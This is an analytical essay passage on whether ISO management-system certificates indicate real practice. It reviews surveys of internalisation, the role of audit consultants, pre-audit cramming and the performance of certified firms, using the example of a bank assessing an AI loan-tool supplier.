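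Sixteen of the 26 studies measure internalisation with survey items. Nine of these measure how far the company uses the requirements in day-to-day operations, and the other seven measure how fully it has developed the requirements themselves. Jang and Lin's survey of 441 firms in Taiwan, one of the seven, covers eight topics, including documentation, standard procedures, training and periodic audits. A ceremonial adopter could do well on several of these because it also has documents and audits.

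Naveh and Marcus, who surveyed 924 companies in the United States and Canada, come closer to the distinction that matters to the bank. They separate installing the standard from two kinds of use, in daily practice and as a catalyst for change. Briscoe and colleagues asked 275 North American firms similar questions. The table gives four items from the two surveys, as Dick and colleagues report them. Its last column lists other possible explanations for a favorable answer.

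| Survey item | Answer that suggests internalisation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| "Are preparations for external audits made at the last minute?" | No | A consultant keeps the records tidy all year |
| Whether staff use the documents written for registration in daily practice | Yes | Staff fill in the forms, but nobody acts on them |
| "ISO 9000 documents are updated regularly" | Yes | The quality department revises them before each audit |
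| "Top management uses ISO data to solve business problems" | Yes | The respondent remembers one good example |

The item on last-minute preparation is clever because it covers a habit that people may not mind admitting. But it can also make substantive adoption look ceremonial, because a supplier whose engineers assess harms conscientiously but neglect their records will also be in a rush before the audit.

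Asking several questions reduces the effect of any one bad item, and Tarí and colleagues recommend a ten-item scale, divided between daily practice and continuous improvement. More questions don't help much if the respondent's whole view of the company is too favourable. A manager who answers the survey may be responsible for the system, or may not know what happens elsewhere in the company. Meyer and Rowan also theorise that organisations whose structure owes more to outside expectations put on more elaborate displays of confidence and satisfaction. If they are right, some of the most decoupled companies will give the most favourable answers.

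Researchers could get more independent evidence by watching the work, reading records that nobody prepared for a visitor, or interviewing several people in the same company separately. These methods are slow, and few researchers have used them. Tarí and colleagues counted just six qualitative studies among their 26, and noted a lack of research comparing the views of managers, employees and certification bodies.

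Most of these studies cover only certified firms, so even a perfect scale wouldn't give the bank its likelihood ratio. Suppose a survey found that 61% of certified suppliers had internalised the standard. This would fit the earlier example of cosmetic preparation, where only half of all applicants were sound. It would fit equally well with a worthless certificate in an industry where 61% of all suppliers were sound. To tell these apart, researchers would also have to measure the practice in companies that failed the audit or never applied.

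### Cases that fit the distinction badly

Some companies adopt a standard for show and later begin to use it in their work. Chountalas, Magoutas and Zografaki (2020), in *The heterogeneous implementation of ISO 9001 in service-oriented organizations*, studied five certified organisations in Greece by interviewing managers and employees, reading documents and observing work on site. Adoption ranged from superficial to substantive, and even superficial adoption could start beneficial changes, at least to a moderate degree.

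The researchers had several kinds of evidence, so this finding doesn't rest on managers' word alone, but five organisations are too few to show how often it happens. It could happen because a supplier that copies a harm assessment procedure from a template still has to put someone's name on it, and that person may start asking to see the assessments.

In *Internalization of ISO 9001*, Allur, Heras-Saizarbitoria and Casadesús (2014) surveyed 110 Spanish organisations that had adopted the standard early, first in 1999 and again in 2011. Organisations that adopted it for internal reasons, such as improving their processes, showed no higher internalisation and reported no greater benefits than those whose customers had demanded it.

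This finding contradicts several earlier studies, including Jang and Lin's, in which internal motivation went with deeper implementation. One possible explanation is that in a survey conducted only once, respondents report their motives and practices at the same time, and a manager who is pleased with the system may wrongly remember having wanted it from the start. The Spanish survey is also limited, because it could include only organisations that were still operating after 12 years. Still, it is a reason not to dismiss a supplier that admits it got certified because Microsoft told it to.

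If adoption can change in this way, ceremonial and substantive describe a company at a particular time, and the difference between cosmetic preparation and implementation help also depends on when one looks. A consultant who leaves behind unused procedures has done cosmetic work as of the audit. If the engineers start using the procedures a year later, the bank gets the practice after all, although the original pass was no evidence that it would. Practices can presumably lapse as well, for instance when the person who cared about them leaves. Auditors could detect either change during surveillance visits if they look at the work again.

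A company that follows every procedure of an ineffective standard is an extreme case of means–ends decoupling, and its auditor is right to pass it. Milder versions seem to be common. In the Greek study, even the organisations that strictly followed ISO 9001 had trouble creating a culture of prevention and balancing standardisation with flexibility. Walgenbach cites critics who doubted that a certificate showed that a quality system was effective at all.

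The rules for certifiers partly address this, because certification is supposed to show that the system can achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, but the organisation sets both itself. A supplier whose objective is to complete a harm assessment before every release can achieve it with assessments that never find anything. An objective to reduce the number of wrongly rejected loan applicants would give the auditor something more useful to check.

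The opposite case is a company with sound practice and poor paperwork. If it fails the audit, surveys of certified firms don't count it as an adopter of any kind, even though the bank would want it as a supplier.

But a missing record sometimes causes real problems. An engineer who knows from experience which groups of applicants a bank's loan tool tends to treat unfairly may do excellent assessments without writing anything down. A colleague who takes over the job can't build on those assessments, and after a complaint nobody can check what the engineer knew at the time. If the bank plans to use the tool for ten years, it has good reason to want the practice to continue after the engineer leaves.

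## What consultants do before an audit, and whether practice changes

A consultant could spend a week with that engineer and write what the engineer knows into a procedure that a successor can follow. Another consultant could write a tidy harm assessment procedure in an afternoon without meeting the engineer. An auditor might accept either document, and either supplier could tell the bank that it had used professional help. So the effect of audit preparation on pass rates and daily practice depends a great deal on which kind of help companies buy.

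### The services on sale

Yahya (2003), in *The Role of ISO 9001*, surveyed 42 of the roughly 46 consultancies in Malaysia that helped firms with the standard. For the 1994 edition, their answers fell into four roles: trainer, coordinator, documenter and adviser. For the 2000 edition, which had fewer technical requirements and put more weight on continual improvement, Yahya found one broad role, the "comprehensive implementer". The results suggest that the content of a standard affects what kind of help companies look for, though they are consultants' opinions of their own work, and the 2000 edition was still new at the time.

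Most pre-audit consulting services may or may not change daily practice, depending on how the consultant and the client use them.

| Service | How it could change daily practice | How it could help only with the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Gap analysis | Managers introduce the practices that are missing | The consultant uses it as a list of documents to write |
| Training | Engineers learn to assess harms | Engineers learn the standard's vocabulary |
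| Redesign of work | No release goes ahead without an assessment | The new process runs only while auditors are due |
| Writing the manual | It records and tidies up what staff do | It describes what the standard asks for |
| Template kit | Staff adapt it to their own work | Staff fill in the company's name |
| Mock audit | Managers deal with the causes of the problems it finds | Staff repair the records an auditor is likely to read |
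| Coaching for interviews | Hardly ever | Staff learn what to say |
| Dealing with the certification body | Hardly ever | The consultant picks the certifier, negotiates and attends the audit |

Redesigning the work is the clearest case of implementation help, while the last two services are nearly always cosmetic. That doesn't make them dishonest, since an engineer who assesses harms well but freezes in front of auditors may need an hour's practice at explaining the job. If coaching helped only engineers like that, a pass would become more informative, but it also helps engineers who have never assessed any harms.

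Consultants seem to find passing the audit easier than changing practice. Yahya cites a study by Fuentes and colleagues in which consultants listed low involvement of managers and employees, and resistance to new responsibilities, among the major difficulties of their work, but thought the certification stage was not that hard. A consultant short of time may therefore be tempted to secure the pass without changing how staff work. This makes premise 3 of the argument, that preparation seldom brings about the practice, more plausible, but it doesn't show how often consultants do so.

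### How many firms use a consultant, and for what

The most detailed survey of this market is in *ISO 9001* (2012), by the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). UNIDO questioned 604 certified organisations in 12 countries in South and Southeast Asia, about two-thirds of which had fewer than 250 employees. It ran the project with ISO and the International Accreditation Forum, then the international body for accreditors. Both partners had an interest in a favourable result, but the report is quite critical in places.

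9001 Council's *Should You Use an ISO 9001 Consultant?* (2020), an article on a trade website, lists UNIDO's figure alongside several others, including one from its own small poll in the United States.

| Where | Year | Firms surveyed | Share that used a consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and Southeast Asia (UNIDO) | 2012 | 604 | 81% |
| Galicia and northern Portugal | 2003 | 305 | about 87% |
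| Western Australia | 1997 | 160 | a majority |
| Catalonia | 2002 | 87 | about 75% |
| United States (9001 Council's poll) | 2017 | 39 | 72% |

The samples differ too much to rank the countries. Still, companies in all of these countries have normally hired a consultant to get an ISO 9001 certificate, so a bank that rejected every supplier that had used a consultant would have few left to buy from.

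Small firms rely on consultants the most. In the Asian survey, every firm with one to five employees had hired one, compared with around 60% of firms with 876 to 1,550 employees. Newly certified firms also used consultants more, at about 85% of those certified for three years or less and about 66% of those certified for over ten years. Some of that difference may come from which firms keep a certificate for ten years, but a growing market for consultants would explain it too.

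UNIDO also asked firms that had used a consultant what the consultant did. Firms and consultants usually shared the work on documents. About 70% of clients wrote their quality manual themselves with the consultant's input, while 22% had the consultant write it. Only 10–13% had the consultant write all their procedures and work instructions. Clients handed over training much more often: between 43% and 60% had the consultant deliver it, depending on whether it was for employees in general or for internal auditors.

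This looks better for consultants than the argument against preparation would suggest, since training can change practice and a firm that writes its own manual has to think about its work at least once. But a client who changes three words in a consultant's draft can truthfully say that the consultant provided input, so the 70% probably includes many clients who only lightly edited a draft.

Some clients did hand over tasks that make little sense to outsource. Fifteen per cent had the consultant do their internal audits, which are supposed to show managers how their own system is working. In 6% of cases the consultant did the management review. The standard requires top management to do this review, and UNIDO points out that a company can't delegate it. Good minutes of the review are of little use to the bank if the supplier's managers have never looked at the results of its harm assessments.

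Around 10% of clients left it to the consultant to choose the certification body, negotiate the contract or coordinate the audit. About another quarter took the consultant's advice on coordinating the audit. Most respondents said their consultant had not answered most of the auditor's questions, so in the typical audit the staff had to answer questions themselves.

None of this establishes premise 2, that preparation narrows the gap in pass rates between sound and unsound organisations. UNIDO surveyed only firms that had passed. If 81% of the firms that failed had also hired a consultant, then consultants made no difference to passing. UNIDO did check whether consultants speed up certification, and found no trend linking their use to the time it took.

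Firms have been getting certified faster, though. About a quarter of those certified for more than ten years had taken six months or less from deciding to seek a certificate to receiving it, compared with about half of those certified within the previous three years. Over the same period, more firms named customer pressure as their main reason for seeking certification. UNIDO links the two trends and doubts that a company can build an effective system so quickly, because before the audit it should have completed a round of internal audits, corrected the problems they found and held a management review.

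### What happened when UNIDO went to look

As well as using questionnaires, UNIDO sent 28 experienced quality consultants on one-day visits to certified firms in early 2010. The consultants had first taken a five-day course with an exam and practice visits on which they compared their marks. By UNIDO's country-by-country figures, they visited about 560 firms. They didn't repeat the audits, but graded each firm on 26 topics, from 1 (no evidence that the firm was doing what it should) to 5 (good enough to serve as a benchmark). They gave a 3 by default, when they saw no reason to doubt the firm.

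Visitors scored their overall confidence in each firm's use of the standard, giving 6% of firms a 5, 43% a 4, 43% a 3 and 8% a 2 or a 1. A 2 meant that the visitor thought an auditor would probably find evidence of a nonconformity. UNIDO estimated that 8% would amount to more than 5,000 certified organisations in the region.

So most certified firms passed an independent check, which is evidence against the idea that ISO 9001 certificates in these countries were mostly empty. But the 92% may overstate how well firms did. Only 46% of the firms UNIDO contacted agreed to a visit. If a fifth of those that refused would have got a 1 or a 2, the true share of poor performers would be about 14%. Several certification bodies also refused to share their client lists, so UNIDO had to find some firms through trade associations and chambers of commerce, and it warns that this probably made the results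 look better. And a grade of 3 after one day on site is weak evidence, because a firm with good documents and a confident quality manager could get it without doing much.

The marks for individual topics are more informative. In the list below, "poor" means a 1 or a 2.

- Quality policy: 4% poor
- Managing the processes that make the product: 5% poor
- Finding the causes of problems and correcting them: 17% poor
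- Continual improvement of the system: 18% poor
- Preventing problems before they happen: 20% poor
- Planning work, checking the results and acting on them: 20% poor

The visitors thought that nearly all the firms ran production properly. If consultants had only supplied paperwork to firms that did nothing themselves, one would expect good marks for the policy and bad ones for production. The weaknesses were in the parts of the standard that require people to look for problems and learn from them. Those requirements are harder for any firm to meet, with or without a consultant, but they are also the most similar to a harm assessment, so the bank should take more interest in the 20% than in the 5%.

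UNIDO checked its visitors' marks against reports from large buyers about which of their certified suppliers performed well and which performed badly. The visitors consistently gave the good suppliers better marks, but the comparison included only eight bad suppliers and 33 good ones, because few of the bad ones agreed to a visit. Croft, the project's coordinator, notes in *ISO 9001 Management System* that the International Accreditation Forum has since adopted the method as a supplement to its usual checks.

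UNIDO broke down the grades from its visits by firm size and by how quickly the firm got certified, but not by whether it had used a consultant. Smaller firms and those certified faster did worse. Small firms use consultants more, but their lower grades may not be because of the consultants, since small firms also have less money and fewer people to run a system. UNIDO attributes the difference to resources.

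The visits don't give the bank its likelihood ratio either, because they covered only certified firms, like most of the surveys of internalisation.

### Cramming for the audit

UNIDO's visitors saw firms on one day, and auditors do much the same. Boiral's 2012 study, based on 60 interviews, describes what companies do before that day. Boiral compares them to students who care more about the degree than about learning the subject. Because the auditor's questions are predictable, a company can work out what to prepare, put the work off, and cram shortly before the visit. Some companies also cheat, for instance by making up records.

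Audit questions have to be somewhat predictable, since the standard is a public document and companies are supposed to know what it requires. A supplier that reads the standard, sees that auditors will ask about harm assessments and starts to do them has responded as ISO would want. Predictability becomes a problem when auditors ask the same few questions at every firm, because a consultant who has sat through 30 audits can then tell the client which parts of the standard to ignore.

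Cramming is harder to classify than either. A supplier that does a year's overdue harm assessments in the two weeks before the audit has really done them and hasn't lied to anyone, and the assessments may even find something. But the bank wants an assessment before each release, and one done eight months later can't stop a bad product from going out. At the audit, the supplier looks much like one that kept up all year, unless the auditor checks the dates. Annual surveillance visits make cramming more work but don't prevent it, because the supplier can cram every year.

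Consultants are like private tutors, who can teach the subject or just the exam. The Brazilian study of school-leaving exams is a reason not to assume that consultants teach only the exam, but a company can outsource more than a student, who has to sit the exam alone. It can let a consultant write the manual, do the internal audits and coordinate the audit visit.

We can't tell from Boiral's interviews how often all this happens. The sixty interviewees can describe how cramming works and make it clear that it isn't a freak occurrence, but they don't represent a random sample of certified firms, and someone who has seen one outrageous case may well spend most of the interview on it. We also can't tell whether companies with consultants cram more than companies without them, many of which could also leave their preparation to the last minute.

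UNIDO's survey gives a more favourable picture. Only about 10% of respondents disagreed that their audit was challenging, and about the same share thought it was too easy. But around half agreed that the auditors had spent most of their time looking at procedures and records, which are easiest for a consultant to prepare. Companies that have just paid for a certificate have some reason to call the audit hard, and people who talk to a researcher about the failings of certification may have reasons to call it easy. The two sources disagree less than they seem to, because an audit can be hard work for the client and still deal mostly with documents.

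### Hands-on and hands-off consultants

If consultants do cause ceremonial adoption, those who do most of the work themselves are the most likely to cause it. These consultants, whom 9001 Council calls hands-on, write most of the documents and run the project from start to finish. Hands-off consultants do the gap analysis, start the documents and then guide the staff, who develop the procedures themselves. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, similarly distinguishes contractors, who write procedures and conduct audits as extra labor, from consultants, who advise.

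In 9001 Council's poll of American firms, clients of hands-on consultants were happier during the project but less happy after the consultant left. During the project, the consultant did some of the work for them and met less resistance from employees. Afterward, managers and staff who had come to depend on the consultant struggled with the system alone, and some called it inappropriate for their needs or even "unworkable". The head of one small IT firm in Massachusetts got the certificate along with a quality manual too complicated to follow.

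Clients of hands-off consultants had the opposite experience. They complained during the project because staff who had to write procedures on top of their normal jobs came into conflict and lost interest. In the months after certification, when they could see what the system did for them, they thought much better of the consultant. In the survey in Galicia and northern Portugal, firms that had used hands-off consultants were also the most satisfied with their quality systems.

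People probably use a procedure more readily if they wrote it. UNIDO sees nothing wrong with consultants writing manuals, as they did in 22% of cases, but says this does little to give staff a sense of ownership. Similarly, in an older survey of 160 certified companies in Western Australia, companies said staff training had a real effect on their culture but had mixed feelings about consultants. Some accused consultants of not knowing the industry and producing too much paperwork.

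But the evidence is thin. Only about 28 of the 39 American firms had used a consultant, so each style had perhaps a dozen clients, and 9001 Council doesn't give separate figures for them. All of these findings rest on what clients said about their own systems.

They may also reflect who hires which kind of consultant. A supplier that wants only the certificate would rather not have its engineers spend months on procedures, so it will tend to pick a hands-on consultant who does everything. Suppose 100 firms hire consultants, 50 just to get the certificate and 50 to improve their work. In the first group, 40 choose a hands-on consultant, and in the second only 10 do. Suppose also that the consultant's style makes no difference, so that a fifth of the firms in the first group and four-fifths of those in the second end up with the practice, whoever they hire.

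Of the 50 firms with hands-on consultants, 16 would then have the practice, compared with 34 of the 50 with hands-off ones. Although the practice would be more than twice as common among clients of hands-off consultants, advising every firm to hire one would not make the practice more common.

These numbers are made up, but there is some evidence for the pattern. In *A study of the ISO 9000 certification process*, Marimon Viadiu and Cristóbal Fransi (2005) examined Catalan companies certified between 1997 and 1999. The companies that gained most saw the certificate as one more step towards managing quality throughout the business. Companies sceptical about the standard were more likely to think badly of their consultant's work. Since the client's attitude is correlated with both the results and the opinion of the consultant, it is hard to credit or blame the consultant for either.

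Selection probably doesn't explain everything. In the American poll, opinions of hands-on consultants fell after the project ended, and a difference in motives between firms doesn't obviously explain why the same firms changed their minds. A firm that only wanted the certificate might have been content to leave the system unused, rather than complain that it was unworkable. The Spanish survey of early adopters also found no link between a firm's original motive and how far it later internalised the standard. If that holds generally, motives can't explain as much as they do in the example. I would guess that both effects are real, but these surveys can't show which is larger.

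### Firms with a consultant and firms without

The closest thing to a direct test of consultants' effect is a Spanish study, *La consultoría en España* (2006). In it, Frederic Marimon, Martí Casadesús and Iñaki Heras asked whether consultants get their clients to adopt the eight principles behind ISO 9000, such as customer focus and decisions based on facts, or only to meet its formal requirements. According to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, they found that consultants did not make it easier for clients to adopt these principles, but they couldn't say that consultants made it harder.

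Consultants were most successful at getting clients to keep improving their processes and least successful at getting them to manage those processes as one connected system. They were also weak at getting clients to use data in decisions. Clients often complained that the consultant's involvement was too brief and superficial to have a lasting effect, and that it left them with a lot of bureaucracy.

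If the finding holds up, it supports premise 3, because help that doesn't change practice is cosmetic, whatever the consultant intended. But the firms in the study had all been certified with a consultant's help, so the results can be used to compare better and worse consultants, but not to show what the same firms would have done alone. None of the studies discussed here identifies a causal effect of hiring a consultant on later practice, in either direction.

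A convincing study would need something unrelated to a firm's motives to affect whether it hires a consultant. Researchers could offer free consultancy by lottery to firms that plan to get certified, or use a subsidy available in one region but not in a neighboring one. They would then need to observe the work in both groups about a year after the audit, including at firms that failed or gave up. They could also test premise 2 by comparing the pass rates of sound and unsound firms in each group.

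### What satisfied clients can tell the bank

There is still a good case for consultants. A firm with ten employees has no quality department, and probably nobody who has read the standard. Yahya lists a lack of expertise among the typical reasons for hiring a consultant, and common obstacles include misreading the requirements and building a system that is much too elaborate. A good consultant can prevent both. Without one, a small supplier whose engineers already assess harms may fail the audit over missing documents, or never apply. Helping such firms pass raises the likelihood ratio.

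Clients also say they are satisfied. In UNIDO's survey, 76% of those that had used a consultant were satisfied and another 21% were very satisfied. The American firms were less satisfied, with an average approval rating of just over 60%.

The 97% is less impressive than it looks because UNIDO's survey covered only firms with certificates, which left out any that paid a consultant and then failed. More importantly, the client and the bank want different things. A supplier that hired a consultant to get a certificate, and got it with little disruption to its work, might be more satisfied than one whose consultant made the engineers change how they prepare each release. The survey could easily have produced the same 97% if all the preparation in Asia had been cosmetic.

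Client satisfaction somewhat influences what consultants offer. Marimon and his colleagues found that clients were more likely to recommend and rehire consultants who passed on the principles of the standard. Since fees varied little, these recommendations were the main reward for doing the job well. This gives consultants who want long careers a reason to help with implementation, at least for clients who care about it. But clients who want only a certificate can also recommend consultants to each other.

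The bank would learn more by asking the supplier's engineers, rather than whoever signed the consultant's contract, and by asking a few months after the consultant has left. By that point, some of the American firms had found that they couldn't use what they had bought.

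## Whether ISO-certified organisations perform differently

If paid preparation had made certificates meaningless, certified firms would on average perform much like uncertified firms of the same size in the same trade. Researchers can check this with records that firms and governments keep for other reasons, such as injury counts and company accounts. Castka and Corbett (2013) reviewed the research on ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 in *Management Systems Standards* and answered with a "heavily qualified" yes when asking whether the standards improve performance. The evidence was better for ISO 9001 than for ISO 14001.

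### Matched comparisons

Comparing all certified firms with all other firms can mislead. In California, companies with larger sales and payrolls were more likely to adopt ISO 9001, and companies with more dangerous jobs were less likely to. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) therefore matched adopters with companies that had looked similar before adoption, for a sample of nearly 1,000 companies.

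The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. In pairs where at least one company closed, the adopter's odds of survival were about 21 times its partner's, though that figure is based on only 94 companies. Few companies in the sample closed, so Levine and Toffel estimate the average gain in the chance of survival at about 4.5 percentage points. Adopters' injury rates also fell slightly.

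The gap in survival could arise even if the standard had no effect, because an owner who plans to shut down next year is unlikely to pay for a certificate. Levine and Toffel checked for signs of trouble by comparing the credit ratings and financial stress scores of adopters and their partners, and found no significant difference. That check would miss a financially healthy company whose owner is about to retire.

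A bank that plans to use a loan tool for ten years wants its supplier to stay in business that long, but a supplier's survival is only loosely connected with what ISO 9001 requires. Safety standards can be tested more directly because they are meant to prevent injuries, which researchers can count. Until recently, the main safety standard was OHSAS 18001, a British standard that ISO set out to replace with ISO 45001 in 2018.

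*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) comb
ined records from some of the world's largest certification bodies, covering 1995 to 2016, with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces. Certification then reduced cases by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by an estimated 24%. These estimates compare the change at certified workplaces with the change at similar uncertified ones, so a general improvement in American workplace safety would not inflate them.

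This is the best evidence against the idea that certificates are meaningless. The employers supply the injury figures themselves, so some of the fall could come from a change in what they record. The figures could also understate the fall, because a working safety system encourages people to report accidents they would once have ignored.

Two studies of listed companies found gains in productivity and profitability among certified companies. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified American manufacturers, which improved more than expected in safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability. Podrecca, Molinaro and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of ISO 45001 on firms' performance*, compared 157 certified companies from several countries with uncertified ones of similar size and past performance, in the same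 industry where possible. Each certified company had more than nine comparison firms on average. In this study, the certified companies' sales did not grow significantly faster over the whole period.

If the certificate helped companies mainly by attracting customers, we would expect the opposite, with higher sales and no change in productivity. Podrecca and colleagues also found a smaller effect on profitability in companies that had already held OHSAS 18001. Those companies already had a safety system, so they had less to change. Both results suggest that building the system matters more than holding the certificate, although the study didn't measure injuries.

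### Better firms, or firms made better

Two effects could explain why certified firms do better: firms that were already good may be more likely to seek a certificate (selection), and getting certified may make a firm better (improvement). Viswanathan and colleagues found both.

Suppose uncertified workplaces have 100 injuries a year, and workplaces about to seek certification have 85 (these two numbers are made up). If certification then cuts injuries by 20%, the certified workplaces end up with 68. Selection accounts for 15 of the 32-injury difference, and improvement accounts for the other 17.

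A buyer who wants a safe supplier should care about the whole gap in performance between certified and uncertified organisations, including any part that certification didn't cause. If a supplier's engineers assess harms now, it doesn't matter to the buyer whether they started because of ISO/IEC 42001 or had done so for years. A certificate could therefore be informative even if it improved nobody, like the diploma in Spence's model.

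The distinction between selection and improvement matters to anyone who wants to change how firms behave. If the bank requires its present supplier to get certified, it should expect only the improvement that certification causes. The same would be broadly true for a regulator that made certification compulsory, because a certificate that every firm holds no longer separates better firms from worse ones. Large buyers who insist on certificates have a similar but weaker effect, so selection measured among volunteers may overstate what a certificate shows about a supplier that had no choice.

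The selection effect in the American data seems substantial. Summarising a 2021 version of the study, Bureau Veritas reported that each additional injury case was associated with a 21% lower chance of adopting the standard. Bureau Veritas certifies firms, so it has an interest in the result.

Even with good matching, it is harder to show that certification itself makes workplaces safer. For example, a new safety director might replace old machines and also apply for the certificate. Injuries would then fall around the time of certification, but they would have fallen without it. This again doesn't matter to the buyer, because the certificate correctly indicates that the workplace has become safer.

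### When the riskier firms certify

Selection can also lower the average performance of certified organisations. King, Lenox and Terlaak argued in a 2005 study of ISO 14001 that certification can help when a buyer lacks credible information about a supplier's environmental performance, as when the buyer is too far away to visit the factory or hear what its neighbours think. But a supplier with something to hide may find a certificate especially useful. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) cites the same study among those that found outside pressure can make the worst performers more likely to certify.

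The researchers looked for this pattern in a survey of 5,147 Spanish firms, of which 1,898 were certified to OHSAS 18001. The table shows accidents per 1,000 employees, averaged across firms.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with time off work | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Minor, construction firms only | 104.6 | 185.6 |
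| Serious, construction firms only | 0.64 | 5.33 |

Across all firms, Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between certified and uncertified firms in deaths, but not in minor or serious accidents. Certificates were most common in construction and metalworking, which also had the most minor accidents. Across 51 branches of the economy, the share of certified firms correlated at about 0.6 with the rates of both minor and serious accidents. After allowing for sector and size, certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents. But certification, sector and size together explained less than 5% of the variation, and certification contributed very little of that.

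The alarming figure for deaths depends on very few events. It averages the rates of individual firms, so one death in a firm of ten people counts as 100 per 1,000. Eleven such firms among the 1,898 would produce almost the entire rate for certified firms. *Enhancing OSH Performance* compared only 100 organisations and found fewer deaths among those certified to ISO 45001.

The Spanish data also show a surprisingly high share of certified firms. About 37% said they were certified, although the standard is voluntary and more than a quarter of the sample had fewer than ten employees. Spain's National Institute of Occupational Safety and Health, which ran the survey, interviewed managers and checked answers against outside data where it could. But if some managers mistook another safety document for a certificate, certified and uncertified firms would look more alike than they are.

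The Spanish and American results could both be true if dangerous industries certify more often, but the safer firms within each industry are more likely to certify. The construction figures fit this explanation, although the certified builders were also larger, and larger firms tended to have fewer minor accidents. The bank will usually choose between suppliers of the same kind of product, so the comparison within an industry is more useful to it. The Spanish survey can't show whether certification improved anything, since it has no figures from before the firms were certified.

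### The weaker record of ISO 14001

Results are more mixed for environmental performance than for safety. Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that American facilities with ISO 14001 complied better with government regulations than those without it. *The Dark Side of ISO 14001* (Ferrón Vílchez, 2017) lists their study among several favourable ones, but also lists others with inconclusive or negative results.

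Ferrón Vílchez then tested whether symbolic behaviour predicts certification, using an OECD survey of 1,961 factories in seven countries. Symbolic behaviour means adopting environmental practices without achieving significant improvements. Factories that behaved more symbolically were more likely to have ISO 14001. This suggests that some of the factories an outsider would most like to avoid are drawn to certification.

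But the survey asked managers how their factory's environmental impact had changed over the previous three years. A factory that had already cut its waste as far as it could would report little change, so its certification might look symbolic. The survey could have reduced this problem by measuring how much each factory pollutes, which is also what its neighbours would want to know.

Aravind and Christmann (2011) took into account how well certified firms had implemented ISO 14001. According to Ferrón Vílchez, they found that firms with low implementation, which had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their systems, did not differ significantly in environmental performance from firms without ISO 14001. Among these firms, certification was therefore not a detectable sign of better environmental performance, which the standard is meant to improve.

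A difference that is not significant can still be real if the sample is small or pollution varies a lot between sites. But the result helps explain why studies disagree, because if only careful implementers perform better, a study's overall result will depend on how many of them are in its sample. Naveh and Marcus's survey of 924 companies found a similar pattern for ISO 9001. Installing the standard wasn't enough, but companies had better operating results when they used it in daily practice and as a catalyst for change.

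Firms that implement the standard carefully do better, but they hold the same certificate as firms that don't, so an outsider can't easily tell them apart. These findings help the bank only if it can find out which kind of supplier it has.

### Which firms implement substantively

In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor studied 170 certified firms in China and found that they adjusted their compliance partly to what their customers preferred, how closely those customers monitored them and what sanctions the firms expected. Two factories with identical certificates could therefore comply differently if one sold to a customer who checked and the other to a customer who only wanted a copy of the certificate.

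Iatridis and Kesidou (2018), in *What Drives Substantive Versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, studied 45 certified manufacturers in the Athens region during the Greek economic crisis that followed 2008. They interviewed managers and asked for evidence such as minutes of management reviews and records of corrective action. Sixteen firms could show that they followed every part of the standard, while the other 29 implemented it only symbolically.

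The symbolic firms had environmental policies, lists of their environmental impacts and written objectives. They did poorly at measurement and follow-up, and updated their documents just before an audit. UNIDO similarly found that certified firms in Asia were weakest at looking for problems and learning from them.

Most of the Greek firms had wanted the certificate to qualify for government contracts, and in 28 interviews managers described pressure from business customers or competitors. These managers saw the standard as a formality. All eight firms that wanted the certificate to reach foreign markets implemented the standard substantively. Their managers said foreign buyers had stopped trusting Greek companies and demanded tangible evidence, and one said partners abroad constantly assessed the firm's performance. Of the ten firms that hoped to cut costs or raise profits, another eight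 implemented the standard substantively.

So customer pressure produced both results, depending on whether the customer wanted a certificate or the practice. If the bank accepts the certificate without further questions, it behaves like the customers of the symbolic firms. It may still benefit from another customer's checks, but only if they cover the engineers who work on its loan tool.

Medium-sized firms were also more likely than small ones to implement the standard substantively (11 of 19, compared with five of 26). Small firms used consultants more in UNIDO's survey, but Iatridis and Kesidou did not compare firms with and without a consultant.

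The figure of 65% may be too high, because a firm had to satisfy every point to count as substantive. One that monitored its emissions closely but kept poor records of its audits would have been classed as symbolic. Under Christmann and Taylor's definition, only firms whose daily routines contained none of the prescribed practices would count as symbolic. The figure may also be too low. The interviewers' proof consisted largely of documents that firms also show to auditors, which a consultant can prepare, so some of the 16 firms classed as substantive may have been better at keeping records than at protecting the environment.

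The sample might also be too favourable, because auditors from the certification bodies had encouraged the firms to take part. Greece in those years was an unusual place to study certification. Managers said the government could no longer afford to monitor how firms applied the standard, while the number of Greek ISO 14001 certificates rose from 455 in 2009 to 1,025 in 2013. We can't infer from 45 firms near Athens what proportion of certificates elsewhere are ceremonial, but the findings make it hard to believe that the proportion is always tiny.

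### How an average can hide ceremonial firms

Certification could lower injuries at certified workplaces by an average of 20% even if many of them changed nothing. If a quarter changed nothing, the rest would need to cut their injuries by about 27% to produce that average.

| Share of certified workplaces that changed nothing | Fall in injuries needed at the others |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 25% | 27% |
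| 50% | 40% |
| 65% | 57% |

These figures assume that all the workplaces started with the same number of injuries. A 57% fall is a lot to expect from a management system, so the Greek proportion probably doesn't apply to American workplaces with OHSAS 18001. But a ceremonial share of a quarter is easily consistent with the 20%, and even a half is possible.

Selection can also hide ceremonial firms. If only careful companies applied for a certificate, and all of them then ignored the manual and carried on as before, they would still have fewer injuries than other companies. A researcher who compared the two groups only once would find a clear difference.

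How much this matters depends on how the outsider uses the certificate. An insurer that covers 500 certified workplaces can rely on the average, because the good ones offset the bad. But the bank is buying one loan tool from one supplier. If that supplier follows the standard only on paper, the bank gains nothing from the conscientious firms that raise the average.

### What the studies leave out about preparation

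None of these studies isolates the effect of preparation, because none compares certified firms that differed only in whether they had paid for it. Consultants were probably common among the firms studied, as they are in every survey of the ISO 9001 market described earlier. The favourable results therefore arose despite any harm preparation does, or partly because it helps. This makes it hard to argue that paid preparation has made all certificates worthless.

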